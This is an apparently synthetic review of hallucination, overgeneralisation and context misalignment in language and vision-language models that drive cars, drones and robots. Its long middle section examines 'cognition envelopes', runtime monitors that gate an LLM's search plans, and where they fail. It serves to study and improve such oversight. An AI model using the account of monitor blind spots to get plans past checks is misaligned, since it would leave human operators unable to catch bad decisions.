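# Hallucination, overgeneralisation and context misalignment in language and vision-language models that control physical systems

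## The three errors and how they reach a physical action

In a cyber-physical system, software senses and acts on physical equipment, such as a drone, a car or a factory line. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives two definitions in its glossary entry *cyber physical systems*. In one, the computing and physical parts jointly determine how the system behaves; the other also counts people among the components. For decades engineers wrote the rules for these systems by hand, for known tasks and conditions. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, describe how machine learning first took over single jobs such as object detection, and how foundation models began to handle reasoning and planning in the 2020s.

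A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then use for many tasks. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026), a review of the field, lists four main types: language models, vision models, vision-language models (VLMs) and vision-language-action models (VLAs). A VLM takes images and text and answers in text, while a VLA takes images and an instruction and outputs movements or a driving path.

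In a physical system, such a model can describe the scene for other software to plan from. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, favours this role, in which the model turns sensor data into named objects in a structured world model. The model can also choose the plan. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, survey designs in which a language model resets goals and limits every few seconds or minutes, while a conventional controller corrects the motion every few milliseconds. A VLA produces the movements itself. The more directly a model controls the motors, the fewer components its mistakes pass through before they affect a movement.

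Alarcón Granadeno, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026) built a system that interprets clues for search-and-rescue drones. The abstract of their paper, *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations*, lists three kinds of error that foundation models bring into physical systems: hallucinations, over-generalizations and context misalignments. The abstract does not define these terms, and other authors use "hallucination" in several incompatible ways, so the terms need working definitions.

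### Working definitions

Let *w* be the world, meaning the actual state of the road, room or machine when the model makes a decision. Let *c* be the context, meaning all the information the model has for that decision, such as images, sensor summaries, maps, the instruction and retrieved text. Let *y* be the model's output, which may be a description, a plan or a movement.

A hallucination is an output *y* that asserts an object, state or fact that the input *c* does not support. One can find it by comparing the two.

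Overgeneralisation is a *y* that follows the usual pattern even though *c* shows that this case is an exception. Detecting it takes two runs that differ only in the decisive evidence in *c*. If that difference would make a competent decision-maker switch from one action to another and the model does not switch, the model has overgeneralised.

Context misalignment is a gap between *c* and *w* that makes the best decision given *c* differ from the best decision given *w*. It can occur even when *y* fits *c* perfectly. A camera that renders a red van as orange creates a gap, but there is no misalignment if the driver should do the same thing either way.

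In an invented example, a car approaches a crossing with a green traffic light. A road worker stands in the lane holding up a stop sign, and an open trench cuts across the road behind the worker. The car should stop, but the model outputs "proceed".

Suppose the camera image shows the worker and the sign clearly. If the model reports that the worker is waving the car on, it is hallucinating, because nothing in the image shows a wave. If it answers "green light, proceed", and gives the same answer when the worker is edited out of the image, it is overgeneralising: it has applied the usual rule that green means go to a case that visibly breaks it. Context misalignment occurs if the camera feed froze a few seconds ago, before the worker stepped into the lane. "Proceed" is the right answer to the image, which shows an empty road under a green light, but the image no longer matches the road.

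In each version the car drives towards the trench on the same command, so an investigator cannot identify the error from a record of what the car did. To identify a hallucination, the investigator needs a log of *c*. To identify overgeneralisation, they also need to rerun the model on an altered copy of *c*. To identify context misalignment, they need an independent record of *w*, which is often the hardest of these to get.

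The labels can overlap. If the model outputs "lane clear, proceed" with the worker in view, and gives the same output when the worker is removed, its first output contradicts the image and does not reflect the decisive evidence. Both labels also apply if a parked van hides the worker and half the lane, and the model outputs "the lane behind the van is clear". The context *c* now omits the worker and does not support that claim, and a careful driver would slow down because the view is blocked. A hallucination can also be true. If the model mentions the trench when no trench is visible, the output is correct but still a hallucination.

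### The definitions against the evidence

The overgeneralisation test does not require a record of the outside world, and researchers already run it. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) pair ordinary images with altered ones that contradict a familiar expectation, such as how many wings a bird has. They sort answers into correct, biased (the usual answer, which the picture contradicts) and other. The share of biased answers is the prior-following error rate. GPT-5 answered 78.3% of questions correctly on the original images and 46.7% on the altered ones; Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 70.7% to 46.6%. On the altered images, errors shifted towards the usual answer, which distinguishes overgeneralisation from confusion.

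Those figures deserve somewhat less weight because both models date from 2025 and have stronger successors. The test was also a stress test, since the prompts reminded the model of the usual pattern before asking the question, and none of the five subject areas is driving or robotics. A second result probably carries over better. When Sun and colleagues cropped or enlarged the decisive part of the picture, the two closed models improved, but several open ones gained little or got worse, so putting the evidence into *c* does not guarantee that the model uses it.

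An unchanged answer can also have several causes. *Chartographer* (2026) alters charts after a model has read the originals correctly, and separates "stale predictions", where the model repeats its old answer, from "noisy updates", where it gives a new answer that is also wrong. Noisy updates were more common. The paper's analysis cannot determine whether a stale prediction comes from memorised charts, chance, a harder variant or a misread image. Overgeneralisation is therefore best used to describe a model's behaviour rather than its cause. The term can also apply to movement. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports a VLA that does well on its training tasks but much worse when the same scene is paired with an instruction that was rare in its training. The paper links this drop to "vision shortcuts".

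The reverse failure also occurs, when *y* changes although nothing decisive in *c* has. *VagueBench* (Qu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) paired 1,303 household instructions with versions that omitted inessential wording, so that "heat up the bread with the microwave" became "heat the bread". Human annotators confirmed that each pair described the same task. Across six agents, the shorter wording cut task success by 19.65% in relative terms and raised the rate of empty plans by 54.10%. A reliable model would respond to decisive evidence and ignore the rest, but the three error terms name only the failure to respond to decisive evidence.

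Context misalignment has a precedent in System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method of hazard analysis in which every controller acts on a "process model", its picture of the thing it controls. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, gives the example of a spacecraft computer whose process model wrongly shows the craft on the ground, so it disables the thrusters while the craft is still in the air. Thomas (2017), in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, lists ways a process model can become wrong, including missing or late feedback, inaccurate measurements and wrong information from outside. Engineers can inspect the process model of a conventional controller, but a foundation model has no equivalent that they can read directly. This is a practical reason to compare *w* with the logged context rather than with the model's "beliefs".

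On long tasks, parts of the context can contradict each other. *ContextFlow* (2026) uses the term "task-state misalignment" for cases where a robot's planner, sensor evidence, stored records and executing component give inconsistent accounts of the task's progress.

*ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough count of how often the decisive fact is missing and how often the model has it but ignores it. Of 30 failed runs of GPT-5-mini on ALFWorld, a text-only simulation of household tasks, 8 never had the needed fact in context, and 20 had it but took an action that contradicted it. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday phone and web applications, the counts were 11 and 10. Missing facts correspond to context misalignment by omission, and contradicted facts to hallucination or overgeneralisation. The counts cover only failed runs of one small model, and a string-matching script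 labelled the household runs. Text simulations also have no cameras that can fail, so missing or wrong facts may well account for a larger share of failures on real hardware.

### Rival classifications

Other authors divide these errors differently, mostly by defining "hallucination" more broadly. *Hallucination Detection in Foundation Models for Decision-Making* (Chakraborty et al., 2024) defines it as an output that could seem plausible but conflicts with constraints, deviates from desired behaviour in deployment or is irrelevant to the task. Developers specify the constraints and desired behaviour for each application. For a planner, satisfying the constraints means that each sub-task is feasible, and desired behaviour means a plan with the highest expected return, so an inefficient plan can count as a hallucination.

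The broad definition of Chakraborty and colleagues has the advantage that it still applies when a VLA outputs only a path or a set of joint movements. These outputs contain no claim, so it is not obvious whether *c* "supports" them. Under the narrower definition, a hallucination is visible only when the model also produces text or some other readable claim, so movement models have to be judged mainly by the two-run test. The disadvantage of the broad definition is that it doesn't separate errors by cause, so every version of the road-worker scene counts as a hallucination.

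Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, instead classify hallucinations by stage: reasoning, execution, perception, memorisation and communication. The perception category covers any internal observation that deviates significantly from the actual environment. The causes they list include a distorted lens, a drifting motion sensor, weak image encoding, and dominance of the language prior, which is the answer a model would give from the wording alone. A technician can replace a lens, but correcting for a language prior requires training or an outside check. The survey's general definition says that agent hallucinations tend to arise inside the agent's own processing. The perception category does not fit this definition well, because it includes faults such as a distorted lens that arise outside that processing.

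The definition closest to the *w*, *c*, *y* scheme is in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025). They require anyone who uses the word to specify a reference world, the part of it that the model can view, and a rule for settling conflicts between sources. An output is a hallucination if at least one of its observable claims is false in the reference world. So the frozen camera leads to a hallucination if the reference world is the road, but not if it is the image. A claim that is merely unverifiable does not count, whereas the working definition counts any unsupported claim. They also separate hallucination from planning errors, in which the model has the facts right but picks a bad action.

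| The road-worker scene | Working term | Chakraborty and colleagues | Lin and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reports a wave that the image does not show | Hallucination | Hallucination | Perception hallucination | Hallucination |
| Model answers "green light, proceed" with or without the worker | Overgeneralisation | Hallucination (undesired behaviour) | Perception hallucination (language prior) | Planning error, or hallucination if the model also reports a clear lane |
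| Frozen image shows an empty lane | Context misalignment | Hallucination (undesired behaviour) | Perception hallucination (sensor malfunction) | Depends on the reference world |
| Model reports the worker correctly and picks a needlessly long detour | None of the three | Hallucination, if efficiency is a criterion | Reasoning hallucination, if the plan is logically flawed | Planning error |

The last row shows a limit of the trio: a model can read the scene correctly and still plan badly.

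### From a small error to a movement

In a physical system, perception produces a representation of the scene, the decision layer turns it into an intention, and control turns the intention into motion. Ma and colleagues argue that small errors grow along this chain, often without any single component failing outright.

A one-second delay that would go unnoticed in a chatbot can use up a car's whole safety margin. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) uses a standard stopping-distance check, *d* = *vτ* + *v*²/2*a* + *m*, where *v* is speed, *τ* the delay before braking starts, *a* the braking deceleration and *m* a safety margin. If the car from the invented scene is travelling at 12 metres per second (43 km/h), with a delay of half a second, braking at 6 m/s² and a margin of 2 metres, it needs 6 + 12 + 2 = 20 metres. Suppose the image shows the worker 30 metres ahead but is one second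 old. The car has covered 12 metres since then, so the worker is now 18 metres away. Even if the model decides to brake at once, the car needs all 18 metres to stop, which leaves no margin.

Such errors grow partly because, as Ma and colleagues point out, the layers rarely pass on their uncertainty. The planner receives "worker at 30 metres" rather than "worker somewhere between 15 and 30 metres", so it commits to an action when it might have slowed down or looked again. The physical state matters too, since the same braking command has a different result on ice.

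Errors can also feed back into later decisions. In the loop that Lin and colleagues describe, the agent updates its memory and its estimate of the world after every action, and bases its next decision on that estimate. Chakraborty and colleagues report a similar effect within a single answer, where one hallucinated phrase makes further hallucination more likely because the model conditions each new word on the earlier ones. In the terms used above, part of *y* at one step becomes part of *c* at the next, which can change the type of error. If the system stores a hallucinated "lane clear" as a fact, the next decision may be faithful to its context even though that context is wrong. Someone who examines only that later step will find context misalignment and miss the hallucination that caused it.

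Du and Chan set out conditions under which errors stay small. In their setup, the model should send the controller an ideal setting *θ*\* but actually sends *θ*\* + *δ*, where the error *δ* represents hallucination. If the control law's command changes by at most *L* times any change in the setting, the error in the command is at most *L*‖*δ*‖. A controller that tolerates disturbances of that size keeps the machine near its intended behaviour. Du and Chan offer this as a design template, not a theorem, and call the widespread lack of formal stability proofs the field's central open problem.

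The template suits numerical outputs better than discrete choices. A target speed that is off by 2 km/h is a small *δ* with a small effect, but any error in choosing between "stop" and "proceed" is large. Stability is also a weaker property than correctness, since a controller can keep the car stable while it drives towards the trench. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues make the same distinction for drones, where a plan can respect every physical safety limit and still be wrong for the mission because it contradicts the evidence. For household planners, *HEAL* (2025) notes that an invented object can lead to navigation errors, failed execution or unsafe behaviour.

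### Silent failure

Some of these errors are easy to detect. A planner that calls for a tool the robot does not have will usually trigger an error message, and the robot does not move. In the opposite case, which Or calls "silent failure", the system keeps running and acts with high apparent confidence on a wrong, incomplete or physically invalid picture of the world.

A hypothetical example from Or, who heads the company STATE16, illustrates this. A warehouse robot is instructed to move to a pallet. Its map is out of date, or something hides a pallet from its sensors, so the aisle looks clearer than it is. The model proposes a shortcut. A filter that looks for harmful instructions finds nothing wrong with "move to the target pallet". The low-level controller treats the old map as valid and accepts the speed command. At 1.2 metres per second the robot needs 0.95 metres to stop, but it can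 rely on only 0.8 metres of clearance. Each component did its job, but none checked whether the picture of the aisle was good enough to act on.

The formal definition of silent failure is stricter than the verbal one. A silent failure occurs when the system authorises an action that would not pass the checks if they had the true state, or when it authorises an action on insufficient evidence for a physical commitment. A robot that crosses the aisle on a stale map has therefore failed silently even if it meets nothing. The formula does not include confidence, which seems right because a model's high confidence in an action is no evidence that its information about the aisle is current.

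Any of the three errors can end this way, but context misalignment is especially likely to. A runtime check, which separately tests a proposed action before the machine carries it out, can catch a hallucination by comparing *y* with *c*. If *c* is wrong, a check that reads the same camera feed will miss the error. The check needs an independent source, such as a second sensor, a timestamp or a human observer.

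### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

A test's design determines whether it can reveal any of this. In an open-loop test, researchers score a model's answers on recorded data. In a closed-loop test, the model's actions change what it sees next. Sun and colleagues' image pairs are open-loop because each question stands alone. ALFWorld is closed-loop, and so is the simulator behind *VagueBench*, where an agent that leaves the fridge shut never sees what is inside.

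Suppose the road-worker scene comes from a recording of a human driver who stopped. In an open-loop test, the model loses a point if it outputs "proceed", but the next frame still shows the car stopped safely where the human left it, so the error cannot build. In a closed-loop test, the car moves and the next frame shows the worker closer. A closed loop can also favour the model, because it may detect and correct the drift from a slight steering error that would simply lower its open-loop score.

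Open-loop tests are particularly poor at detecting context misalignment. The recording usually stands in for both *c* and *w*, so the two can differ only if testers introduce a gap, for example by blurring the image or removing a camera. In a simulator, testers can measure the gap exactly because the true state of the simulated world is available, but faults such as a dirty lens appear only if a programmer has included them.

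## Search-and-rescue drones that interpret clues

Researchers at the University of Notre Dame in Indiana develop swarms of small drones that search for missing people. When a drone spots an object such as a hat or a backpack, the team has to judge whether it belongs to the missing person. Cleland-Huang, Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms*, used a language model for this judgement and gave an example of how it can go wrong. They told the model that a missing cyclist rode a red bike, but the picture showed a blue one. The model called the blue bike relevant to the search in one run and irrelevant in another.

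Either answer is defensible. Witnesses misremember colours, so a blue bike beside the right trail might still be the cyclist's, though it might also be anyone's. But the context was the same in both runs, so the evidence cannot explain why the answers differed. A team would redirect its drones if told the bike was relevant, and continue its search unchanged if told it was irrelevant. None of the three error terms describes this kind of inconsistency. Both answers also mention a mountain bike, which the prompt did not, and if the picture does not show what type of bike it is, that detail is a small hallucination. The picture was AI-generated, so the example shows that such reversals can happen, but not how often they do on real searches.

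The 2025 system, called CAIRN, had three kinds of guardrail: a measure of how uncertain its beliefs were, a comparison of costs and benefits, and "advocate" personas. The group tested it in simulation with GPT-4o. The group's next system still measures uncertainty and cost, but its main check is a probability map of where the missing person could be, which involves no language model.

### From a photograph to a search task

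Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues presented this newer system in April 2026, in the paper that lists the three errors. It starts when a drone's object detector finds a possible clue. Software locates the clue on a terrain model and sends a single image to a four-stage pipeline that uses GPT-4 throughout. For every stage except the first, the software looks up about five pieces of search advice and adds them to the prompt. Processing a clue takes about 12 seconds.

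In the paper's running example, the missing person is an elderly man with glasses, an orange sweater, blue plaid trousers and gym shoes. The captioner describes the drone's image as a pair of broken glasses with a cracked lens, on a rock. The relevance checker compares this caption with the description of the man and rates the clue "high" on a five-step scale from "none" to "very high". It can draw on advice, including that a clue matters more if it closely matches the person's known clothing or belongings.

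The task planner then receives the rating, the reason for it and a list of the terrain under, next to and near the clue. It returns the areas to search in order of priority, which in this example are Trail-10, Trail-11 and Lake-5. Finally, the triager decides who carries out the plan. It can give the task to the drone that found the clue, put it in a pool for the whole swarm, or send it to a human operator for review first. The choice depends on the clue, the weather, the drones' positions and batteries, the man's last known position and the time since then. In this example, the triager sends the task to the pool.

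In this example, the relevance checker's stated reason is that the glasses match the description and lay beside a dirt path, possibly on the man's route. Neither the caption nor the description printed in the paper mentions a path or a route. Unless the full prompt included these details, the checker hallucinated them, even if the photograph does show a path. The task planner then receives this reason, and its top two suggestions are trails. The trails are real and come from the terrain model, but the unsupported reason may have helped to rank them first.

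In the same example, the triager's input describes the weather as bright, snowy and hot, and the triager assigned the task anyway. The description is presumably a careless placeholder, but sensors on real drones also produce impossible readings.

A mistake in the caption is hard to correct because the relevance checker receives only the caption, not the photograph. If the captioner had mistaken a broken bottle for glasses, the rating "high" would have been consistent with the caption, but the caption would have been wrong. The captioner's hallucination would then have caused context misalignment in the relevance checker.

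### Three kinds of check

Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues distinguish their cognition envelope from two existing kinds of check. In self-critique, which they call metacognition, a model reviews and revises its own reasoning. For the glasses, this would mean asking GPT-4 whether "high" was a sound rating. A safety envelope sets hard physical and operational limits, such as a permitted airspace or a minimum battery level, and would stop a drone that could not get back from Lake-5. Neither check tests whether an elderly man could have reached Lake-5 in the hour since his last known position. The cognition envelope is designed to test this, using a model that reasons differently from the one that made the plan.

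They see the same gap in the usual guardrails for language models. Input and output filters, or a second language model acting as judge, typically do not establish whether a decision fits the evidence in the field. An external check against that evidence is semantic because it concerns what the plan means for the search rather than whether the drone can fly it.

An envelope has five components, (*d*, *e*, *M*, *s*, *G*). The decision under test is *d*, and *e* is the evidence that bears on it. An external model, *M*, evaluates *d* given *e* and produces a signal, *s*, which the gate, *G*, turns into a verdict. For the missing man, *d* is "search Trail-10"; *e* includes his last known position, the elapsed time and the terrain; *M* is the probability map; *s* consists of scores for Trail-10; and *G* accepts the plan, alerts a human or rejects the plan.

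The same form fits quite different decisions. In another of the paper's examples, a language model proposes cancer treatments. *M* would be a database of evidence linking tumour mutations to drugs, and *s* would combine the strength of that evidence with a score for agreement with clinical guidelines. This example was worked out only on paper.

The envelope treats the drone pipeline as a black box, testing the proposed search area and ignoring the caption and the rating. Two reasons are given for this design: the stages already contain some local self-checks, and a separate envelope for each stage would add complexity and running time. As a result, a hallucinated clue gets through whenever it leads to a plausible search area. If the "glasses" on the rock had been a broken bottle, the envelope would still have accepted "search Trail-10", because it was reasonable to search near the man's last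 known position.

A second component, the Mission Cost Evaluator, checks whether a task is worth the time and battery power it would use. The experiments did not include it, so they provide evidence only about the probability map.

### How the map scores a plan

The map divides the terrain into cells and gives each cell *k* a probability proportional to *R*(*k*) × *A*(*k*). Reachability *R* reflects how easily the person could have walked to the cell from their last known position, given the terrain, slope and water. The reachable zone grows as time passes. Affinity *A* reflects how strongly features such as trails, buildings and shorelines tend to attract lost people or guide their movements. The current version has 11 kinds of feature. Because the map multiplies the two values, a cell with high affinity but very low reachability, such as a shoreline across an uncrossable river, scores close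 to zero.

Software groups the cells into search areas and scales their scores *q* to add up to 1. It then computes two numbers for the area in the plan. The percentile rank *r* is the area's place in the ranking, from 1 for the top area to 0 for the bottom one. The ratio to the top, *ρ*, is the area's score divided by the top area's score. The ratio shows when the area in the plan ranks second but is far less probable than the top one.

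A third number, the normalised entropy *H* = −(1/log *n*) Σ *q* log *q*, describes the whole map of *n* areas. It is 0 when all the probability lies in one area and 1 when it is spread evenly. The gate accepts a plan if both *r* and *ρ* reach their acceptance thresholds. Otherwise, it alerts a human if either reaches its lower threshold, and rejects the plan if neither does. All four thresholds change linearly with *H*, from strict values at *H* = 0 to loose values at *H* = 1.

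This example uses four search areas, each treated as a single cell, with invented scores and thresholds. Acceptance requires both *r* and *ρ* to be at least 0.8 when the map is certain, but these thresholds fall to 0.6 and 0.5, respectively, when it is completely uncertain. An alert requires *r* of at least 0.6 or *ρ* of at least 0.4 when the map is certain, and these thresholds fall to 0.4 and 0.2, respectively, when it is completely uncertain.

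| Area | *R* | *A* | *R* × *A* | *q* | *r* | *ρ* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trail-10 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Accept |
| Trail-11 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.67 | Accept |
| Lake-5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.33 | Alert |
| Woodland-2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.08 | Reject |

The entropy of this map is 0.82, so the thresholds are near the lenient end of their ranges. Acceptance requires 0.64 for *r* and 0.55 for *ρ*, while an alert requires 0.44 for *r* or 0.24 for *ρ*. Lake-5 misses the percentile threshold for an alert but meets the ratio threshold, so a human looks at it.

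Now suppose the map gives the four areas much more uneven probabilities of 90%, 6%, 3% and 1%. The entropy drops to 0.30 and the thresholds tighten. Trail-11 still ranks second, but it is 15 times less probable than Trail-10, so the gate sends it for review. The gate rejects Lake-5 and Woodland-2.

A nearly flat map has the opposite effect. With 28%, 26%, 24% and 22%, every area has a ratio of at least 0.79, so the gate accepts the top two areas, sends the other two for review and rejects nothing. In the paper's design, a less certain map is meant to involve humans more often. It does here, but it also leads the gate to accept more plans. This is defensible, because a map that favours no area gives no grounds for rejecting one, but an operator should then read "accept" as "no objection" rather than as support for the plan. The paper also proposes monitoring the envelope's reliability and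 switching to cautious behaviour or human oversight when it is low, which would counteract the looser acceptance rule.

### The tests

For the tests, the team chose five regions of the United States where real searches had taken place and wrote two scenarios for each. One followed a documented case, with details such as clothing invented where the reports were incomplete, and the other was hypothetical. In one scenario, set in Kittitas County, Washington, a three-year-old girl in a red sweater, hat and mittens is missing, and a drone finds a pair of red mittens on the ground. Two team members who had not developed the pipeline or the map created the tests.

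Each of the 10 scenarios came in seven variants: the original; one with a blurred, damaged or partly hidden clue; one with an irrelevant clue (an old boot, in the case of the girl); one with different drone or mission settings; one with different weather; and two with the clue far from the last known position. The team also set the elapsed time to 10, 20, 40, 60 or 90 minutes.

The pipeline judged relevance correctly for 57 of 60 clues, with 47 true positives, 10 true negatives, 3 false negatives and no false positives. The perfect score on irrelevant clues is weaker evidence than it seems, because a system that wrongly accepted 26% of them would still reject all ten about one time in twenty. The paper's two examples of irrelevant clues are also easy: an old boot in the search for a small child, and a child's toy in the search for an adult hiker. A blue bike in the search for a red one would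 be a harder test.

The false negatives came from two scenarios. In one, a bird flew in front of the clue and hid most of it, which is context misalignment by omission. In the other, the pipeline failed to recognise the significance of campfire smoke in a search for a lost hiker. This might be overgeneralisation, because a model that relied on the usual rule of matching items to the missing person's clothing or belongings would dismiss smoke. A rerun in which only the smoke changed would be needed to distinguish this from ignorance about signals. The paper proposes adding advice about smoke to the material that the pipeline looks up, which should fix this case but not other unfamiliar ones.

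The envelope could not catch either mistake because it tests search plans, and there is no plan to test when the relevance checker marks a clue as irrelevant. In search and rescue, a missed clue may well be the most serious error.

For the map, the team reported 360 tests, 240 with clues near the expected search area and 120 with remote ones. Ten scenarios, seven variants and five elapsed times would give 350. The reported totals fit six variants, without the irrelevant clue, and six elapsed times, so the team may also have run each scenario at its original elapsed time. In any case, the 360 tests are largely the same 60 situations at different times, so they give less independent evidence than 360 separate situations would.

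| Clue location | Approved | Sent for review | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 53% | 43% | 5% |
| Remote | 26% | 30% | 44% |

These figures are for a map that did not take the clue into account. The main reasons for withholding approval were distance from the last known position, too little elapsed time, and barriers such as rivers and cliffs. The team then updated the map with the clue, which raised the probabilities around it, and repeated the exercise. Approvals increased for both near and remote clues, and most remaining objections were to clues in places the person was unlikely to have reached in time.

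### What a rejection means

The tests did not specify which area the drones should search in each scenario, so a rejected plan could have been good or bad. The 44% therefore doesn't measure the share of bad plans that the envelope caught, and a gate that rejected 44% of plans at random would produce the same figure. The gap between 5% and 44% shows only that the gate responds to location and time, as its designers intended.

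Some of the rejections may well have been mistakes. Suppose the girl's red mittens really are several kilometres from where she was last seen, in a place she could not have walked to according to the map. Someone may have driven her there, or the last sighting may have been wrong, so a search coordinator would still want to know about the mittens. To measure how well the envelope works, experienced searchers would have to label plans as good or bad beforehand. One could then report what share of the bad plans and what share of the good plans the gate blocks. Without such labels, the percentages cannot support the paper's conclusion that the approach "can detect flawed or unsafe decisions".

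The paper's answer to the rejected remote clues is to update the map, since a relevant clue is evidence of where the person has been. This is reasonable, but it weakens the check. The pipeline adds a clue to the map when it rates the clue's relevance as medium or higher, so the same rating both leads to the plan and raises the probability of the area that the plan proposes to search.

The blue bike shows how this could go wrong. In the run that classified the bike as relevant, the map would shift towards it and the gate would become more likely to approve a search there, while in the other run the map would stay the same. The same photograph could therefore give the checker two different maps of where the cyclist might be. The tests did not show how often a false clue leads to an approved search in this way, because the pipeline accepted none of the ten irrelevant clues.

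After an update, the last known position, the elapsed time and the walking speeds are still independent of GPT-4, so they can count against a clue that lies too far away. But the task planner and the map use the same terrain model. If that model omits a footbridge, the planner may leave out the far bank and the map will treat it as unreachable. The paper acknowledges more generally that evidence the envelope shares with the language model can introduce confirmation bias, and that the envelope's own logic may contain faults that silently let bad plans through or block good ones.

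The affinity scores describe how lost people usually behave, so checking a plan against the map can miss overgeneralisation. If the planner applies the usual pattern to a person who is an exception, the plan will tend to match the map, because both favour the trail. The check is more likely to flag the plan if the planner correctly recognises the exception and proposes an unusual area. It is therefore better suited to catching arbitrary or impossible plans than overgeneralised ones.

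It is also unclear whether the envelope works better than self-critique. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues expect a self-critique layer to have the same problems as the pipeline, citing research that shows language models are often overconfident and fail to detect gaps in their knowledge. They describe this as a hypothesis and have not yet tested it. The argument is plausible for a wrong caption, since a later stage that does not receive the photograph cannot correct it. It is less convincing for the dirt path, where a second reading of the same two texts might be enough to find the unsupported claim.

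The models were of the GPT-4 class, well behind what was available by late 2026, so their error rates are weak evidence about a pipeline built today. The team ran GPT-4 at a low temperature, which reduces variation between runs but does not prevent consistent errors. They tested isolated decisions instead of whole missions because a realistic mission in their simulator takes between 15 minutes and more than an hour, and isolated decisions allowed many more cases. As a result, they never followed an approved plan to see whether it led to the missing person.

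### A simulation with known positions

*A Joint LLM and Optimization Agent Solution for Drone Scheduling in Victim Search Missions* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a later study by another group, simulates a different system in a search where the missing people's true locations are known. Five hikers go missing in an area of 7 by 7 kilometres, divided into 784 cells. A language model receives a map and a short report. According to the report, the group set out for an overlook, and a passing hiker saw them at a fork in the trail at about 10:00. The report describes them as a parent with a seven-year-old, a married couple and a fit 22-year-old. The simulator then sends the family to a pond, the couple to a campsite and the young hiker to the overlook, but the model does not receive these destinations. In each round, the model ranks the most promising cells, and a conventional optimiser assigns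 ten drones to them and makes sure that each has enough energy to return.

With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the language model, the system found all five hikers in all five runs. Three methods that used hand-built probability maps based on the same clues found 2.6 to 3.0 hikers on average. None of them ever found all five, even the one that updated its map for the hikers' movement and for areas already searched.

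The Notre Dame design uses a hand-built map to check the language model. In Zhang and colleagues' scenario, the language model was the better guide, so a gate that relied on one of their maps might have held back good plans. This result is suggestive at most, because none of those maps is the Notre Dame one and all five runs used the same terrain and the same report. But it shows that disagreement between a model and a map is not enough to tell which is wrong.

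In the simulation, the prompt states that impassable cells cannot contain victims and must receive zero priority, but 26.3% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's responses gave priority to at least one such cell. This is a hallucination if a priority score amounts to a claim that a hiker may be there, because that claim contradicts the context. It is overgeneralisation if the model scored every cell along a likely route and ignored the exception. A second run with the cell marked as passable would help to distinguish the two. The optimiser's feasibility check does not prevent these errors, but it removes impassable cells before any drone leaves, so the errors did not lead to flights.

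| Language model | Responses with impassable cells | Hikers found (of 5) | Runs in which all were found |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12.5% | 4.8 | 4 of 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26.3% | 5.0 | 5 of 5 |
| Qwen3 Max | 29.4% | 5.0 | 5 of 5 |
| Qwen Plus | 50.0% | 5.0 | 5 of 5 |
| Qwen Flash | 93.0% | 1.6 | 0 of 5 |

The model with the fewest impossible outputs was not the most successful, and Qwen Plus found everyone although half of its responses contained an impassable cell. The number of outputs a filter removes is therefore a poor measure of the quality of those that remain, and the 44% calls for caution for the same reason. Filtering can also leave cells that are safe to search but far from anyone missing. In the run for which the paper compares the models' first maps, Qwen Flash's top cells after filtering lay along a short central stretch, away from all the hikers. The drones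 could fly there safely and find nobody. Such a plan would pass a safety envelope, so a semantic check would be needed to catch it.

The optimiser also helped by assigning the drones so that the language model didn't have to. When Zhang and colleagues let DeepSeek V4 Pro assign them directly, the share of responses with impassable cells rose to 52.1% and the system found everyone in only two of five runs. They ran all the models without extended reasoning, so the same models could probably do better with it.

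### Field trials

Cleland-Huang and colleagues planned to put CAIRN on physical drones in autumn 2025. The later paper on cognition envelopes still lists deployment on physical drones as future work, and its tests involved no flights.

Other groups have since flown related systems. *SkySearcher* (Vianello, Morilla-Cabello and colleagues, 2026) puts a small vision-language model on a drone that looks for objects such as a bicycle or a rowing boat. Before the flight, a larger model lists things that tend to be near the target, such as a dock for a boat, and estimates their usual distance from it. During the flight, the small model looks for these cues. When it detects one, software raises the probability that the target is at about the estimated distance from the cue. When the camera covers an area without finding the target, the software lowers the probability there by 10%.

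In one simulated search for a bicycle, the model mistook a truck's tyres for the bicycle. The drone flew closer, as it does after every apparent find, and from there the model corrected the error. Unlike a cognition envelope, this check uses the same model again, but with a new and better image. The closer look takes extra flight time, and it can also wrongly reject a real target. The planner avoids a spot for the rest of the mission after a failed confirmation, so the drone would not return to that target.

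In 107 simulated searches, the system reached its target 81.3% of the time, compared with 22.5% for the best of three other methods. The real-world evidence is limited to one search of a 22-by-20-metre area from a height of 5 metres, in which the system located its target to within a metre. The system chose every viewpoint, but a human pilot flew the drone between them, partly to comply with flight regulations. Misjudging a clue in an area that small wastes only seconds, but it could waste much more time in an area like the largest Notre Dame region, which covered about 66 square kilometres.

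*Towards Reliable Aerial Ground Vehicle Collaboration* (2026) reports a field mission closer to disaster response. The researchers set up a scene with smoke, hazard cones and mannequins, and did not tell the system where the hazards were. A drone photographed the area section by section and sent the images with their coordinates to a laptop, where a vision-language model decided whether each one showed a hazard. The researchers present the mission as a proof of concept. Deciding whether an image shows smoke is also simpler than working out who owns a pair of glasses found on a rock.

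## Household robots told to use objects that are not there

Someone may tell a household robot to use an object that it cannot find. This is likely to be common. *VLN-NF* (2026), a navigation benchmark, cites a memory experiment in which people misremembered an item's location about once in seven attempts. The robot can search, ask or decline, but it can also plan as though the object were there. *HEAL*, a study from the University of California, Riverside, measured how often language models do that.

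### From a scene list to a formal goal

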